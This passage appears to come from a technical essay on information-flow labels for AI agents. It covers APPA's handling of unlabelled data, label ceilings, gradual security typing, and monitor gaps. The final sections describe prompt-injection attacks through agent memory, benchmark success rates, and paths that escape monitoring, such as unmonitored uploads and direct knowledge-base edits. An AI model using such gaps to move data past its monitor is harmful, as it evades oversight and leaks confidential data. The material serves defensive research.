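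Chen and Siek (2023), in *Quest Complete*, defend treating constants written into a program as public by default. They argue that only the programmer can know whether a constant is secret, that most are not, and that passwords should not be in program text anyway. This argument is good for constants but does not carry over to an agent's data, which mostly arrives at run time from files, mailboxes and web pages. Some of these sources can properly hold secrets, such as a confidential contract on a company drive.

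### Carrying an unknown label

Kravchenko and colleagues use the third treatment in APPA, where unlabelled data does not get a position between trusted and untrusted. APPA instead keeps a partial label (L, S). L is the established label, which is the join of all the labels known so far, and S is the set of sources whose labels are still unresolved. Combining two pieces of data joins the first parts and merges the second:

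(L₁, S₁) combined with (L₂, S₂) = (L₁ ⊔ L₂, S₁ ∪ S₂)

Suppose the agent reads the unlabelled contract and a labelled finance report, then tries to email a summary of both to the lawyer.

| Step | Established readers | Unresolved sources |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | Anyone | None |
| The contract arrives without a label | Anyone | Contract |
| The finance report arrives | User, lawyer, finance director | Contract |
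| The model requests the email | User, lawyer, finance director | Contract |
| A conversion labels the contract | User, lawyer | None |

The agent can proceed until it requests the email, because no earlier step depends on who may read the contract. At that point, APPA looks for a conversion (which Kravchenko and colleagues call a cast), trusted software that the deployer has registered for labelling this source. The conversion could be a fixed rule for a folder, or a classifier that reads the document. Each conversion has a declared ceiling, the most permissive label it may return.

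If the returned label is within the ceiling, APPA joins it to the established label and removes the contract from the unresolved set. The lawyer is still a permitted reader, so APPA allows the email. If no conversion exists, or the conversion fails or returns a label outside the ceiling, APPA refuses the email and reports that the contract's label is not established.

An email to the supplier would fail even without any conversion, because the finance report's readers already exclude the supplier and labelling the contract can only remove more readers.

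Waiting in this way lets a company connect unlabelled tools immediately and add labels where refusals show they matter. But the agent also learns about restrictions late. When a labelled file would restrict the conversation, APPA can warn the agent beforehand, and the agent can read the file in a separate branch. APPA cannot give this warning for an unlabelled file, and by the time a conversion labels it, its text is already in the main conversation.

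### What a ceiling guarantees

Proposition 3 in the APPA paper combines a guarantee that needs no assumption about the conversions with one that depends on their accuracy. Let λᵢ be the label that conversion i returns and cᵢ its ceiling. Higher labels are more restricted here, so the ceiling on permissiveness is a lower bound on the label: cᵢ ⊑ λᵢ. After k conversions, the final label therefore satisfies

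L ⊔ c₁ ⊔ … ⊔ cₖ ⊑ L ⊔ λ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ λₖ

The monitor enforces this bound by rejecting any answer that exceeds a ceiling, so the bound holds even if an attacker completely controls the classifier. No conversion can lower the established label L.

The second guarantee, mentioned earlier, is that any check passed with the converted labels would also pass with the correct ones. Write λᵢ* for the correct label of source i. If λᵢ* ⊑ λᵢ for every i, then

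L ⊔ λ₁* ⊔ … ⊔ λₖ* ⊑ L ⊔ λ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ λₖ

A ceiling cannot ensure that every conversion meets this condition.

Suppose the company's legal folder contains contracts, which only the user and the lawyer may read, and price lists, which the sales team may read too. The deployer sets the folder's ceiling at {user, lawyer, sales team}, because a stricter one would over-label the price lists. If a classifier mistakes the contract for a price list, its answer is within the ceiling, so the agent can email the maximum price to the sales team. If the classifier returns "anyone", APPA rejects the answer, so this mistake cannot lead the agent to send the price to the supplier.

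The protection depends on how well the folder is sorted. If it contains a single press release, the deployer must either over-label that document or raise the ceiling to "anyone", which protects nothing. If every document in the folder has the same correct label, the deployer can use that label as the ceiling, but then a fixed rule could assign it without a classifier. A useful ceiling is simpler for integrity, because a deployer can set it at "untrusted" for all outside web pages, and then no text on a page can cause a classifier to mark the page trusted.

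### Adding labels to a program one at a time

Kravchenko and colleagues took the idea of partial labels from gradual security typing, a field that lets programmers add security labels to an existing program bit by bit. Disney and Flanagan, in *Gradual Information Flow Typing*, start with a program that leaks a salary:

```
salary := 58000
print(toText(salary))
```

To fix it, the programmer labels `salary` secret and adds a check to `print` that its input is public. `toText` doesn't have to change, because the run-time system tracks labels through all code, old or new. The text that `toText` produces is therefore secret, and `print` rejects it. The programmer can later add labels to the types, which describe what each variable and function may hold, to catch the mistake before the program runs. An AI pipeline can start the same way, with labels at the sources and checks at the sinks, if the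 software in between passes the labels along.

In Disney and Flanagan's system, an unlabelled value is public by default, while an unlabelled type accepts data with any label. These defaults let old code work with new code, but they do not protect sensitive data, such as a salary, that nobody has labelled.

*Gradual Security Typing with References* (Fennell and Thiemann, 2013) extends the approach to memory that a program can overwrite. In its notation, "?" marks a level that the system checks only at run time. In one example, a function adds confidential information to a report if a flag is on, then passes the report to another function, such as one that posts to Facebook. With the flag off, posting is harmless, but a conventional type checker rejects the call because it does not connect the flag with the destination. With "?" in the types, the harmless call runs, and the program stops if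 somebody posts with the flag on.

### When removing a label causes an error

Language designers expect a gradual language to satisfy the dynamic gradual guarantee. *First-order Gradual Information Flow Types with Gradual Guarantees* (Bichhawat, McCall and Jia, 2020) describes this as the requirement that less precise annotations should not cause more run-time errors. If the guarantee holds, a developer could treat every refusal as a real conflict between labels rather than the result of a missing label.

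Toro, Garcia and Tanter (2018), in *Type-Driven Gradual Security with References*, found that this expectation can conflict with noninterference. A simplified version of their example is:

```
y := true
if secret then y := false
```

If `y` is labelled secret, the program runs. Suppose the programmer replaces that label with "?", which *Deriving a Simple Gradual Security Language* (2015) defines as a label that can stand for any other. When `secret` is true, the no-sensitive-upgrade rule allows the assignment only if `y` is secret. Since "?" might mean public, Toro and colleagues' language stops the run, so removing the label causes an error in a program that leaks nothing. Allowing the assignment could reopen Fenton's leak, so they kept noninterference and gave up the guarantee. They left open whether any language could have both.

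Later researchers achieved both by changing different parts of the design. Bichhawat and colleagues replaced the no-sensitive-upgrade rule with a static analysis of what the untaken branch could have written.

In *Reconciling noninterference and gradual typing* (Azevedo de Amorim, Fredrikson and Jia, 2020), an annotation can check a value's label but not change it. A public number therefore stays public when a program passes it to a function that marks its input as secret, whereas in the language of Toro and colleagues it becomes secret. As a result, under the 2020 design, the function's annotation cannot protect a value that is missing the secret label it should have had from the start.

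Chen and Siek keep the rule and still let annotations raise labels. They attribute the conflict to letting "?" label actual data. In their language, "?" may appear in types, but every value and memory cell has a definite label when the program runs. They proved that this design satisfies noninterference and the gradual guarantee, and they checked the proof of the gradual guarantee by computer.

This is a convincing solution for programming languages, but it requires somebody to identify the secrets first. Chen and Siek acknowledge that the system cannot infer which data is secret and must be given that information as input. An unlabelled contract lacks this input. APPA therefore keeps unknown labels at run time and does without the gradual guarantee. If the contract's label is removed, APPA may refuse an email to the lawyer that it used to allow.

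### Paths the monitor does not cover

A default can take effect only where the monitor examines the data. If the agent runs a program that uploads the contract through an unmonitored network connection, no check ever uses the contract's label, even if it is correct throughout. Garby and colleagues write that "a flow-tracking guarantee holds only where the tracking reaches". The untracked retry loop around CaMeL was one such path.

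Exporting text can have the same result. If the agent saves its summary to a shared folder as a document with no field for labels, anyone with access can open it in a browser without the monitor checking. If the agent later reads the summary back without a label, the most restricted default still protects it. But if the tool that reads the folder labels everything in it public, the summary gets a wrong label, and the default for missing labels does not apply.

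In tests on AgentThreatBench, Kravchenko and colleagues measured the effect of leaving one path unchecked. The simpler of the two FIDES configurations they built did not check what went from the agent's memory to the user. With ordinary prompts, it completed all 150 runs of the memory tasks, while APPA completed only 71. When the prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions in the data, 103 of 150 attacks through memory succeeded against this configuration, while APPA stopped them all. Such a gap is easy to leave open because the configuration that had it completed more tasks in ordinary use.

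Finding every path in advance is hard. In their work on tracing security incidents, Cai and colleagues analysed the source code of GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, and found 1,895 calls that could bring in untrusted data. Many are probably harmless, but a developer who wants complete tracking has to account for all of them. Even that would not cover an attacker who edits a document in the agent's knowledge base without going through the application. The application handles only the later retrieval, and if its records still list the document as trusted, the default for missing labels does not apply.

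A company can monitor more of the system or block the paths that bypass the monitor. *SafeFlow* tracks only the events that the agents' software exposes, whereas Kairos and *Flowsh* monitor file and network operations beneath the agent's tools, so they can cover programs that developers did not label. The company can also deny the agent any network connection that does not pass through the monitor. For the knowledge base, it can store a cryptographic fingerprint of each document with its label, and treat the document as unlabelled if it no longer matches the fingerprint.
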